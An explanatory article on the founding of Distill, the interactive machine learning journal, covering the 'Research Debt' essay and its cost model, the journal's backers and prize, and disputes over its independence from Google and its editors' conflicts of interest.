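# The founding of Distill: its aims, the "Research Debt" essay and the 2017 launch

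## What was Distill, and what was launched in March 2017?

Distill was an online journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, a deep learning research group inside Google, founded it to publish unusually clear explanations of research, often with interactive diagrams, and to give such work the standing of a proper scientific publication. The journal formally launched on March 20, 2017. Its volunteer editors announced a hiatus on July 2, 2021 (Distill, 2021), and the journal's overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still listed the hiatus as indefinite in November 2026.

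### Papers, preprints and peer review

Most machine learning research in 2017 reached readers as PDFs of text, equations and fixed figures. Researchers submitted these papers to journals or, more often, to the field's big annual conferences. Many also posted them as preprints on arXiv, a public server, without waiting for reviews. In *Distill*, a launch-day post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, Mohamed and King (2017) listed surveys, posters, blog posts, videos, demos and podcasts among the field's other channels. Explanation outside the paper was therefore already common, but researchers got little credit for it.

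Much of the credit depends on peer review. A journal editor or conference chair sends a manuscript to other researchers in the same area, who look for errors, ask for changes and recommend acceptance or rejection. Preprints and blog posts skip this step. While arguing for self-publication in the 2021 notice, Distill's editors granted that journal-led review can catch unreliable results, spare readers papers that aren't worth their time, give junior researchers comments they might not get elsewhere and make competing groups answer each other's criticism. But they doubted that review is very good at catching errors.

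The founders thought this system was too limited in the kinds of work it could accept. Carter and Olah (2017) complained in *Distill*, their announcement on Google's research site, that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but no venue for interactive explanations, partly because a static format can't include an interactive diagram. Someone who built one could go without academic credit or write a conventional paper around it, which Distill called a "proxy paper" and which took extra work. On the overview page, they also blamed conference deadlines for much unclear writing. This was the founders' own diagnosis, and Carter and Olah gave no number for the "many significant contributions" they said failed to count.

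### What an interactive article is

An interactive article is a web page that readers can manipulate as well as read. When they move a slider, draw a shape or change a setting, the figure recomputes. People also call such an article an explorable explanation when its author means readers to learn through this kind of play. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at the start-up investor Y Combinator and an adviser to the journal, wrote Y Combinator's announcement, *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017). In it, he imagined articles that would combine explanation, code, data and visualizations in one environment, where users could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He called this form aspirational.

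*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), from the autumn of 2016, gives a better idea of what Distill had. It is about a popular method for drawing maps of data. If each item in a data set comes with hundreds of measurements, it is a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, which nobody can look at. The t-SNE algorithm lays the points out on a flat page in a way meant to represent the original arrangement faithfully. The user has to pick a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has, and the picture can change a great deal with the choice.

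The article has a playground in which the algorithm runs in the reader's browser, step by step. The authors then feed t-SNE data whose true shape they know and show what comes out. Two clusters, one of them ten times as spread out as the other, end up looking about the same size, because the algorithm expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones. Five hundred points of pure random noise seem to form dramatic clumps at perplexity 2. Three clusters of 50 points each, unevenly spaced, keep their spacing well at perplexity 50, but with 200 points in each cluster none of the perplexities that the authors tried gave a good result. A conventional paper could have put all of these warnings into sentences and fixed figures. In the playground readers can produce a misleading map themselves and watch it change with the setting. (Whether they learn more that way is another matter, and the authors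 didn't test it.)

*Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (Carter, Ha and colleagues, 2016) went further and put a trained neural network on the page. The reader writes something, and the network adds more strokes. In another figure the network draws 50 possible continuations at each point, green where they veer right of the chosen stroke and orange where they veer left. This shows where only one next move was likely and where the same line might still have become an "a" or a "g". The last figure shows the activity of all 500 of the network's memory cells while the reader writes. Cell 494, for example, seems to anticipate when the pen will lift. The network had to be small to run in a browser, and most of what it writes is gibberish. Still, the article comes closer to Nielsen's ideal than the t-SNE article does, because it includes a working model. Readers could probe the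 model and adjust how much its strokes varied, but they couldn't rebuild or retrain it.

### The founders, and why Olah left a successful blog

Carter came from newspaper graphics. *Shan Carter*, a collection of posts on the visualization blog FlowingData, includes interactive work for The New York Times, including a piece with Mike Bostock on how American states shifted between the parties over the decades. Carter also worked with Daniel Smilkov and D. Sculley at Google on TensorFlow Playground, which Labocine describes as a transparent neural network that anyone can play with in a browser. By the launch, Carter was a software engineer at Google Brain and Olah was a research scientist there.

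Olah had got there without a university degree. He dropped out to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges that 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him for its podcast, calls bogus. He then worked on machine learning independently and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. Along the way, he received $100,000 to work on his own projects. In the interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that the adults in his life had been unsupportive until he got the money, and that unusual choices are much easier once a third party has validated them. He seems to have wanted Distill to give other people similar validation.

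By 2017 Olah also had a personal blog on deep learning. Its articles had drawn more than two million reads, and university courses around the world used some of them. On March 20 he told his readers that he didn't plan to write more such articles there (Olah, 2017).

By his account, he was best at digesting and explaining other people's discoveries, and he found it hard not to think of that as secondary in a field "called, well, research". The worry became acute around the spring of 2016, and his work often felt illegitimate to him. His answer was the idea of research debt, the work a field has left undone in digesting and explaining its ideas, which later readers must make up for. If fields do build up this debt, the people who reduce it are doing work their field needs.

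He had meanwhile found that others felt the same pressure to work on something else. There were excellent jobs for a good "research distiller", his name for a researcher whose main contribution is explanation, but the routes to them were unofficial and invisible to outsiders, so aiming for such a career was a large gamble. A journal and a prize would begin to change that.

His next reason was that blogs don't share credit fairly among co-authors. A personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner, even when others did the work with them, and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators and often plays down the individuals inside the company. Olah wanted a neutral venue that listed authors and their affiliations at the top of the page, as an ordinary paper does.

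Finally, the blog's success had become a burden. Most of its articles had taken him 50 to 200 hours, and he felt that every new post had to match them. He also wanted to write about animal welfare and leaving university, but felt that using the attention of deep learning readers for that would be an abuse. Moving his technical writing elsewhere meant the blog could be personal again.

The post is partly an advertisement for the new journal, but it is a first-hand account, and its admission of insecurity was hardly needed to promote the journal. It also shows that Olah already had an audience, with two million reads. Olah wanted recognition for this kind of work and a place to publish it that didn't belong to anyone in particular.

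### Why sources give both 2016 and 2017

Distill published articles for half a year before it launched. The first, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), is dated September 8, 2016, and explains ways to extend neural networks that process sequences such as text or speech. The t-SNE article was out by October 18, when its authors corrected a problem that Laurens van der Maaten, one of the method's inventors, had pointed out. The other two that year were the handwriting article, which FlowingData (2016) wrote up on December 14, and one by Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Olah about a checkerboard pattern that appears in computer-generated images.

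The operation was small and informal. Olah was an author of three of the four articles, and in the fourth Wattenberg and colleagues thank him and Carter "for creating this platform". According to Distill's page for prospective authors, the earliest articles were reviewed informally, before there was an official policy. Even so, RSIP Vision's *Computer Vision News* (2016) was already treating the site as a publication in November 2016, when it cited the t-SNE article as "Distill, 2016".

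The formal launch followed on March 20, 2017. Google, DeepMind and Y Combinator published posts that day, as did Olah on his blog, and OpenAI welcomed "today's launch" in *Distill* (2017). The founding essay, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), is dated March 22, but Olah had already used its central idea in his farewell to his blog.

Distill's start can reasonably be dated to either 2016 or 2017. Writing in Distill in 2018, the editors dated the formal launch to "a little over a year ago" and added that the journal had operated informally for several months before it. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* numbers issues by month, so the first issue, from September 2016, is volume 1, issue 9, and March 2017 is volume 2, issue 3. ML Anthology's *Distill 2016*, an outside index, lists four papers under 2016. The 2021 hiatus notice uses both counts, mentioning five years of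 support for authors in its opening and four years of experience with the journal later on.

Distill's end date is also slightly unclear. The editors let papers already under review go ahead, and Distill lists two articles on graph neural networks after the notice. The last issue is from September 2021.

### A journal, a prize and a set of tools

In March 2017, Carter and Olah announced a research journal, prizes for outstanding work, and tools to make interactive articles easier to produce. They called the three together an ecosystem.

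The journal's launch added the formal features of scholarly publishing to the existing site. Nielsen listed an ISSN, the serial number libraries use to identify a periodical, and membership of CrossRef, which registers permanent identifiers for articles. Distill's articles would also appear in Google Scholar, a search engine many researchers use to follow citations. He promised original research as well as exposition, though the launch articles he named were all expository. Reviews took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each article had its own repository, where reviewers posted their comments. The editors explained in 2018 that readers could later read the review discussion and see how an article had changed since publication. The prize was to be annual, with awards of $10,000.

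A web page can hold an interactive figure, but plain HTML, the markup language of the web, has no built-in way to handle scholarly references or footnotes. Distill's tools added both. According to Distill's guide for authors, an author wrote an ordinary HTML file and added one line to load Distill's script, which formatted the article in the browser. To cite a source, the author put a short tag in the text and the details in a reference list in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. The script then printed a number, showed the full reference when the reader hovered over it, and could build the bibliography at the end. Other tags produced footnotes and highlighted code, and layouts let a figure sit in the margin, extend beyond the text column or fill the screen.

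Distill's tools handled typesetting and references, but authors still had to make their own figures, which required both design and programming. The guide recommended drawing programs such as Adobe Illustrator for static figures and D3.js, a programming library for web graphics, for moving ones. Distill warned authors that an outstanding article often takes more than 100 hours, which is well within the range Olah had reported for his blog.

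People also used the framework outside the journal. Posit (2020) describes a package built on it that lets scientists who use the programming language R produce articles and websites in Distill's format. When the editors stopped publishing the journal in 2021, they left the template available to anyone who wanted to publish in the same style.

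## What does "Research Debt" argue, and how well does the argument hold?

Distill's founders asked researchers to spend 100 hours or more explaining ideas that were often someone else's. They gave their reasons in *Research Debt*, a short essay that Olah mostly wrote and Carter illustrated.

"Research Debt" begins by comparing research to climbing a mountain. Newcomers spend years climbing what earlier researchers piled up, then add a stone at the top, which makes the climb slightly longer for whoever comes next. In mathematics the peaks are now so numerous and steep that nobody could climb them all in a lifetime. People tend to accept this and even take pride in it, because the mountain's height seems to reflect the field's progress. Olah and Carter think that good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make the climb "massively easier", and they call the climb "a mountain of debt".

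The "debt" in the title comes from technical debt, which programmers run up when they write software quickly in a way that will cause trouble later. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah gave the example of messy code with bad variable names and no documentation, which gets a feature out sooner but is hard for anyone else to build on.

Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, when nobody has explained an important idea well. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies or language for them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which persist because fields often get stuck with whatever they developed first. For example, physicists call an object with extra electrons negative, and some mathematicians think pi is the wrong constant, since a full turn is 2π. The fourth is noise. Researchers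 face countless papers, and may have to struggle through a whole paper to get the one sentence they want. Olah and Carter suspect that experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

"Research Debt" does not estimate how much of the effort needed to reach a research-level understanding is avoidable. Some ideas are hard however well anyone explains them, and even in a field with perfect textbooks, the amount to learn would keep growing.

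### Why explaining an idea often means changing it

Olah and Carter think a field's ideas need more work, or at least the public versions of them do, so editors alone can't fix research debt. Some researchers have a much better version of an idea in their heads than anyone has published, partly because journals don't usually want a better way of thinking about an old result. Distillation means working out that better version, with its abstractions, notation and pictures. This can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

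"Research Debt" argues that there is no easy way to clear the debt, and that many researchers would each have to do some of the work. One person writing a textbook would be spread too thin, because they would have to polish every idea from scratch. Less skilled non-experts lack the deep understanding needed to refine the ideas.

The point about textbooks is easy to overstate. The essay's own references include Needham's *Visual Complex Analysis* and Nathan Carter's *Visual Group Theory*, each by a single author, so one person can evidently do a great deal for one subject. The point about non-experts depends on the task, because summarizing a paper accurately takes less expertise than finding a better notation for it.

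Others had made parts of this case before, and Olah and Carter mostly added the name and an argument about the burden of poor explanation. They cite the mathematician William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which Olah later described as an account of how to kill a field: someone takes all the easy results, explains them badly or not at all, and moves on. Nobody else can then get credit for redoing the work, and nobody understands it well enough to build on it. They also cite Timothy Chow's *A beginner's guide to forcing*, which treats the lack of a really clear account of forcing, a difficult technique in set theory, as an open problem. For interactive work, they cite Bret Victor's *Explorable Explanations* (2011).

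### What it costs to understand everyone else

Interpretive labor is the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another. The person explaining can do most of this labor, or do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle. Olah and Carter cite Elizabeth Van Nostrand's 2015 piece *Interpretive Labor* and David Graeber's book on bureaucracy, *The Utopia of Rules*, as sources for the term. Van Nostrand also commented on their essay.

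The split of effort between author and reader matters more as the audience grows, because the author explains an idea once and every reader has to work through it separately. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in total. If an article took him 200 hours, it would save readers as much time as he spent if each saved a little over seven seconds.

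Suppose that a field has N researchers who all want to understand each other's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, for a total of *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours. Across the field, the time spent explaining grows in proportion to N, while the time spent understanding grows roughly with the square of N.

This example uses invented numbers that aren't in the essay. Suppose hasty authors spend 40 hours on an explanation and each colleague then needs 4 hours to understand it, while careful authors spend 100 hours and each colleague needs only 1.

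| Researchers in the field | Hours each if all write hastily | Hours each if all write carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 109 |
| 21 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 236 | 149 |
| 137 | 584 | 236 |

In a field of ten researchers, careful writing takes more time than it saves. It breaks even at 21 researchers, and at 50 it saves each of them 87 hours. The table also shows why Olah and Carter think that the quality of explanation limits the size of a field. If each researcher has 236 hours to spare, up to 50 can keep up with each other's work if they write hastily, or up to 137 if they write carefully. Past that limit, researchers specialize in narrower areas and the field fragments.

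The model unrealistically assumes that all researchers read each other's work. With these numbers, the extra 60 hours spent on a paper save time overall only if more than 20 colleagues try to understand it, so a paper with five serious readers should probably stay rough. The model therefore supports distilling a field's central ideas more strongly than it supports making every paper beautiful.

Olah emphasized this more in the interview. He thought an explanation becomes much more valuable once it is better than all the alternatives, because far more people then read it. His tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, had been read several million times. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours compared weeks of one author's work with a day saved for each of thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of students.

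The model also assumes that extra hours make an explanation clearer, which may not be true. Olah said that when experts hear that their explanation is hard to follow, they often keep adding detail, which overloads the reader's working memory and makes the problem worse. The experts don't notice because they already know the terms and why the idea matters. In that case, both *a* and *b* go up. The essay doesn't measure either quantity, so the model shows that better explanations could save a field a lot of time, but not how much they do save.

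### Who pays and who saves

In the field of 50, an author who spends 60 extra hours writing carefully saves 49 colleagues 3 hours each, or 147 hours in total. But careful writing adds 60 hours to the author's own total whatever the others do, raising it from 236 to 296 if they write hastily and from 89 to 149 if they write carefully. The field therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, because each author saves time by writing hastily even though all 50 would be better off if everyone wrote carefully.

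"Debt" is a slightly misleading name. A programming team often has to live with its own bad code, but when researchers leave an idea undigested, the extra work falls mostly on strangers. Pollution might be a closer comparison. In the essay's model, digesting an idea does save effort overall, but that saving gives no individual a reason to do the work.

Olah and Carter grant that some researchers are obscure on purpose, perhaps to make their work look difficult or to keep competitors from catching up, but they doubt that this drives most good researchers. They think the main problem is that distilling isn't worth the time it takes away from getting new results. They also reject the idea that researchers don't enjoy distilling. In their view, plenty of people want to do it but get too little support, because others don't see it as a real research contribution.

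The evidence for this is mostly the authors' experience. They didn't survey researchers or count the people who wanted to become distillers, and *Research Debt* concedes in a side note that other fields may be different, "or I'm not cynical enough". Their distinction between bad incentives and lack of support is also fuzzy, because they blame some of the noise on a system that rewards people for being "prolific", and a lack of credit is an incentive too. They mainly doubt that most researchers want to be hard to understand.

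By 2021 Olah had given up part of the diagnosis. He told 80,000 Hours that he no longer thought lack of reward was the primary obstacle. Distillation is hard, and the people who do it have a strong internal motivation. Even if a tutorial counted as much as an ordinary paper, it might take five times the effort, and few people would make that trade for the credit. (The journal's editors came to a similar view.)

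Olah had also expected that publication in a peer-reviewed journal would persuade institutions to reward unusual work. He found that flexible institutions judged such work on its merits wherever it appeared, while traditional ones thought Distill was too weird. Journal publication made a difference only to a small group in between. These are one person's impressions, but he had spent years on the project, and they count against his own reasons for starting it.

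Research debt is still real, because a field can lose a lot of time to bad explanations whatever stops people from writing better ones. But the case for the essay's remedy is weaker, because credit for one paper won't persuade people to do the work of five.

### What readers did with the idea

Keer (2017), in *Research debt, double distilled*, wanted the same thing for physics. Keer had finished a physics thesis with the standard line "I love physics but I'm bad at research", and had wanted to leave academia. Research distillation was fairly close to what Keer had wanted to do instead. Keer is one example of the frustrated distiller whom Olah and Carter describe, and admitted that the enthusiasm was mostly self-interest.

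Keer was more optimistic about the work of explaining research than "Research Debt" is. He thought that truly excellent explainers were probably rare, but that it seemed very easy to improve on current explanations, and that anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic could put them online. Both views can be right, since improving on a poor explanation is much easier than transforming an idea. Keer also thought that repeatedly going over the same ground could lead to original research, and that it went deeper than refining existing ideas.

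Keer mentioned in the comments that once an idea makes sense, it starts to feel obvious or boring, and writing it up becomes unpleasant. This obstacle has little to do with careers. Keer suggested writing while the idea is still exciting. Kalid Azad, for instance, started the mathematics site *Better Explained* as a student, while still working the ideas out.

The essay also found readers among people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki page last updated in August 2020, quotes the essay and defines distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. Lizka (2022) used the same definition in *Distillation and research debt* and reported sharing the essay and using its terms regularly. Lizka also advised readers to post summaries and book reviews, which is a looser idea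 of distillation than the original, since a good summary can make a subject easier without changing how anyone thinks about it.

*Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) came closer to the specialist role that Olah and Carter wanted, and a commenter on the post pointed readers to their essay. Wentworth had published one post about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so long, and still didn't think the explanation was very good. *Call For Distillers* proposed two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller would explain other people's published work, perhaps with a grant. An "adjunct" would work directly with a researcher or small team and write up their thinking.

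The adjunct avoids much of the incentive problem, because someone else spends the extra hours and the researcher saves time. But the role may not create a lasting career. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas from the researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu was doing this as a step toward technical research. Wentworth expected that path to be common, but thought long-term specialists would become better distillers.

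Another AI safety post, *the benefits of distillation in research*, compares itself to Olah's essay and adds a benefit that the cost model leaves out. Researchers who are stuck on a problem may get further by borrowing another research program's way of looking at it, but only if they can find and understand that program's ideas. Distillation makes this easier and can also produce new questions. This is plausible, but the post's main example is fictional, and its author states only "shallow confidence" in a graph of how distillation would speed up research.

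Oderinwale (2025) returned to the idea of research debt in *Distilling Research at Scale*, a post on the blog of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute. Oderinwale thinks the debt is growing because people produce papers faster than explanations, and calls for "cognitive compilers", tools that decode technical research. Distill is the post's main example.

Oderinwale's most useful proposal is to reuse explanations. Someone whose paper relies on t-SNE, the mapping method from Distill's early article, could embed an existing interactive figure, so a good figure would only have to be built once. Oderinwale also wants shared annotations and measures of impact that give interactive articles proper credit. Oderinwale says academics won't take part unless it helps their careers, which is the explanation Olah had largely abandoned, but reusable parts would also help with the difficulty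 Olah blamed instead. Oderinwale doesn't measure the debt either, but suggests that projects record how long readers spend on an explanation and how much their comprehension improves, which would help to fill in the missing values of *b*.

Oderinwale's proposals are mostly about templates, shared work and academic credit, though a "cognitive compiler" sounds like something an AI system could be. In comments on *Call For Distillers*, one reader had already asked when large language models could start to distill, and another had wondered about getting GPT-3, an early example, to try, mostly for entertainment.

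If a language model can explain a paper to each reader on request, it lowers *b*, the effort each reader needs to understand the paper, without extra work from the author, and the trade-off in the essay largely disappears. That would help most with poor exposition and noise. Bad notation and undigested ideas would remain if the model only rephrased the paper. To distill an idea in Olah and Carter's sense, the model would have to find a better way of thinking about it, and other researchers would have to adopt that way of thinking.

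## Who backed Distill, and how independent was it?

Olah and Carter believed that people who wanted to explain research got too little support. When they announced Distill, they said they were working "in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research, and others". They called Distill "an independent organization", though Google employed them both and they made the announcement on Google's research site.

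Most of the outside help went to the prize or to the steering committee, a group of advisers from machine learning and data visualization.

| Organization | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Employed Olah and Carter, the founding editors | Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, helped fund the prize |
| DeepMind | Shakir Mohamed sat on the steering committee | Sponsored the prize |
| OpenAI | Andrej Karpathy sat on the steering committee | Greg Brockman, a co-founder, helped fund the prize |
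| YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm | Michael Nielsen sat on the steering committee | None announced |
| Open Philanthropy, a charitable grantmaker | Staff administered the prize | $25,000 for the prize |

OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research were not the founders of Distill. Nielsen described Olah and Carter as "the key people behind the overall vision and execution". In OpenAI's post, Brockman and Karpathy promised Karpathy's time and Brockman's money, but no funding from OpenAI. Mohamed and King said that DeepMind itself was a sponsor of the prize. They also called Distill independent, but they were not really outsiders, because DeepMind and Google had the same parent company, Alphabet.

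Google paid the editors' salaries, but the editors wrote in 2018 that they worked on Distill as volunteers, on top of their normal research jobs. Carter and Olah mentioned no money from Google for the journal. Even so, everyone who accepted or rejected articles in the first two years worked for Google, and many of the articles came from Google too.

### The steering committee

Mohamed, Karpathy and Nielsen announced at the launch that they were on the committee. Xavier Bruhiere, a data engineer who wrote about Distill for Packt Hub, also named Mike Bostock and Amanda Cox as members. Bostock created the D3.js graphics library and had worked with Carter on graphics for The New York Times, where Cox was a data journalist. In 2018 the editors thanked Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, for his part in the committee's work, so he was evidently a member too.

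Carter and Olah wrote that the committee led Distill, while Nielsen, who sat on it, wrote that it supported the two editors. Nielsen's version fits the journal's rules better, because Distill's publishing guidance made each editor responsible for publication decisions in their own subjects. The committee's known duties were smaller. Its members helped find an independent editor when Distill's own editors had a conflict of interest, and anyone worried about plagiarism or misconduct could contact them individually.

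The committee gave Distill advice and some well-known names, which probably helped the new journal look respectable, but there is no sign that it could overrule or replace an editor.

### The Distill Prize

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning had an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, according to Distill's prize page. That would cover 12 awards of $10,000 each. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000, so the other three gave $75,000 between them, perhaps also in equal shares.

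The prize committee planned to make awards every year from 2018. Each year, it would consider work done before January 1 and decide by the end of February. The number of awards would depend on how much outstanding work there was. People could nominate others but not themselves.

Work published anywhere was eligible for the prize, and Distill articles had no advantage. The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. This design was sensible because the prize could also recognize the many people who explained machine learning in blogs, videos and lectures, without requiring them to spend 100 hours or more on an article for a new and unproven journal.

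Open Philanthropy explained its grant in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, a note that Distill's staff reviewed before publication. It made the grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. First, it thought the prize might encourage researchers to understand deeply how machine learning systems work, and it expected this understanding to make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about these systems, and thought they might be more willing than others to think about the risks. It thought clearer explanations might eventually make the systems easier to interpret too, but this was not a major consideration.

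Open Philanthropy thought its $25,000 grant would probably make no difference to the prize. It estimated a 60 percent chance that the prize would have gone ahead at the same quality without the grant, a 30 percent chance that it would have gone ahead at lower quality, and a 10 percent chance that it wouldn't have happened at all. It was more confident that its help with administration would be of significant use to Distill.

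Despite its funding and administrative support, the prize still had no winner by August 2018, almost six months after the planned decision date. It had attracted 59 submissions. The editors wrote in their Distill update that several were lecture series many hours long, which they hadn't expected and had no good process for judging. They also admitted they had been perfectionists, and set a new target of Thanksgiving, in late November.

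No later announcement of a winner has been found. Distill's prize page lists none, and the journal's overview page advertises "$10,000 Prizes" alongside the notice of the indefinite hiatus. The editors' long account of the journal's troubles in 2021 doesn't mention the prize. Neither Distill nor Open Philanthropy explains on its prize page what happened to the endowment. Somebody may have received an award privately, but that couldn't have given explanatory work the public recognition Olah wanted for it.

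The delay also makes it unclear how separate the prize was from the journal in practice. Distill's editors apologized for the delay as their own and wrote of "our evaluation of the content", so they seem to have judged the submissions, or at least been closely involved. The same volunteers were already struggling to keep up with the journal, which left the prize open to delays even though it was legally separate.

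### Was it a Google journal?

In June 2018 Kent Anderson asked on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, whether Google had become a journal publisher. Anderson had founded the blog and had run several journals and publishing businesses. He suspected that Distill was Google's "house" journal and that Google didn't want to admit it.

Anderson noted that Google owned the journal's web address, and he could find no record that Distill, or the "Distill Working Group" that nominally published it, existed as a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and an advisory board member about the journal, but nobody replied. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals, he answered that those had carried the companies' names.

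Anderson also suggested that Google might not want to admit to publishing a journal because it could then look more like a media company than a neutral platform, and take on a publisher's legal liabilities. He had no direct evidence for this, and two researchers starting a journal and neglecting the paperwork would explain the facts about equally well.

His author counts need more care. He reported that 21 of the 26 authors in Distill's first ten articles worked for Google, and that 12 had been editors of the journal. But only three of them had been editors. He got 12 by adding six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization researcher who had recently become the third editor.

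Distill's list of articles for the same period has 28 author credits, shared among 15 people. Editors were a fifth of those people, although Anderson put them at "nearly 50%". By Anderson's own account, Satyanarayan became an editor two months after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) came out in March.

The Google figure has the same problem. If Anderson's five outside authors were five different people, Google employed the other ten, which is two-thirds of the total rather than the four-fifths his figures imply.

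Even by the better count, Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the ten articles, a very high share for the founding editors of a journal that called itself independent. The share later fell. Of the next 20 entries in Distill's list, leaving out the two editorials, six had Olah or Carter as an author. (One of the six is Circuits, a whole series of articles, so this slightly understates how much they wrote.) Distill also came to depend less on one employer, since Olah moved to OpenAI and Satyanarayan to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

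Google's large share of authors doesn't prove that the editors favored their colleagues. In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, Mullenbach (2017) welcomed the journal but thought that companies were more likely than universities to hire people to explain and visualize research. Companies could also afford far more computing power. Mullenbach mentioned a worry that authors could "steal" citations by explaining an idea better than the original paper did. If companies were better placed to explain research, a journal that rewarded explanation would tend to reward them even if its editors were fair.

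Distill published the reviews of every article it accepted, but let rejected authors decide whether to share theirs. Outsiders could therefore check how the editors had treated accepted articles by their colleagues, but not whether they had held other people's submissions to a higher standard. A list of the rejected articles would make the editors' fairness easier to judge.

Anderson was also wrong about the prize, which was open to work from any venue. He described it as money for whoever wrote Distill's best papers, with the advisory board as judge, and wondered how that could work when so many of the authors were editors. Because the prize wasn't limited to Distill, that problem mostly did not arise. He was right that nobody had announced a winner.

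Some of his advice, such as adding "a management layer", was typical of a publisher. Distill had readers and citations without one, and it's not obvious how one would have helped. His complaint about transparency was stronger. A short public statement of who owned Distill, who paid for it and what Google could decide would have answered most of his post.

The founders may have been thinking of a different kind of independence. When Olah called Distill "a neutral platform", he meant that co-authors would share credit fairly, and Distill offered prospective authors neutrality in the same sense. The journal seems to have provided this, since by 2021 the editors reported that most articles had several authors, often from different institutions. But a journal can share credit fairly and still rely on one company for its editors and web address, and Anderson was asking about the company.

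### Editors who were also authors

Conflicts of interest were common, because few people both understood machine learning and wanted to make interactive articles, and many of them knew each other. At first, editors with a conflict asked steering committee members to help find somebody independent. The editors singled out Goodfellow for his "patient assistance" with this. By August 2018 conflicts were so frequent that they wanted a way to handle them without bothering the committee.

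Under the new rules, editors could not take part in reviewing a paper they had written or couldn't be objective about. Instead, they would choose a temporary "acting editor" from the relevant research community, who had to be at arm's length from the authors. The journal would name the acting editor if it published the article. During the review, editors had to disclose any earlier relationship with an author.

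The rules came out two months after Anderson's post. But the editors didn't mention him, and he had noticed at the time that they were already revising their review process. The changes made conflicts more visible. They also moved the choice of an independent editor from the steering committee to Distill's editors, so if Olah and Carter submitted an article together, their colleagues on the journal would pick the editor who judged it. Readers would have to assess that editor's independence from the published name and reviews.

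The editors expected such conflicts to become rarer as their team grew. Satyanarayan, the first to join, brought expertise in data visualization and in how people interact with computers, but he also worked at Google Brain and had just written an article with both founders. Recruiting from outside this circle was hard because so few people outside it did this kind of work.

Helping authors created another conflict. The editors sometimes spent so many hours improving a submission that its authors offered them co-authorship, which the editors wrote in the 2021 Distill hiatus notice would have been a fair reward. But an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently, and even if another editor took over, critics could object that Distill was publishing another article by one of its editors.

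By then the editors were defending articles by editors, which they had earlier treated as a temporary embarrassment. They argued in the notice that these articles were one of the good things about Distill, because each took an immense effort to try something new in scientific publishing. Few people were interested, so editors wrote a good part of the journal. Some authors, including Satyanarayan, had become editors only after publishing there. The editors suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing.

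This is a reasonable defense of the articles but a weaker one of the journal. The early articles on t-SNE and handwriting show that the founders' circle could produce unusual work, but readers can enjoy an article without knowing whether its reviewers would have accepted it from a stranger. The claim that readers were happy was also a guess based on page views and informal comments.

The editors seem to have recognized this, and granted that it might look dubious for a journal to publish the people who ran it, even when someone at arm's length made the decision. For this reason they had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have found valuable, even though Olah and Carter had started Distill partly to give people like themselves somewhere to publish.

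## What did the founders expect the journal to achieve, and did it?

Distill's founders hoped that a journal would bring academic credit to people who explained research, and that more researchers would then write explanations. The editors later called this their "theory of impact". The founders also expected that readers would understand more by working with models directly, that new notations and pictures would lead to discoveries, and that machine learning would become easier to control.

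### From publication to academic credit

In the 2021 hiatus notice, the editors described Distill as "an adapter between traditional and online scientific publishing". Peer review would make an interactive article a proper publication. A DOI, its permanent identifier, would make it easy to cite, and Google Scholar would count the citations. Employers would then see a publication record they recognized, so researchers who wanted to make such work could do so without hurting their careers.

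Distill completed the formal steps quickly. When researchers and programmers discussed the launch online that day, one academic said that many computer science hiring committees unofficially sifted candidates by looking them up on Google Scholar, so a listing there could matter a lot. Another was more pessimistic, because many European universities judged researchers by Web of Science, a commercial index that chose which journals to count. A new journal also needed strong papers to build up its citations, but researchers with strong papers usually wanted to publish in a journal that was already well cited.

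A member of the Distill team replied that they had held 80 conversations in three weeks, mostly with academics, and that the response had been extremely positive. But it is easier for an academic to praise a new journal than to count its articles in a hiring decision, which might mean arguing with colleagues.

Distill wanted people to treat its articles as primary publications rather than as the "accompanying blog post" for a paper elsewhere, so it considered only work that differed substantially from anything formally published. This spared authors the "proxy paper" that the founders had complained about, but an author whose department ignored Distill couldn't easily publish the same work at a conference as well.

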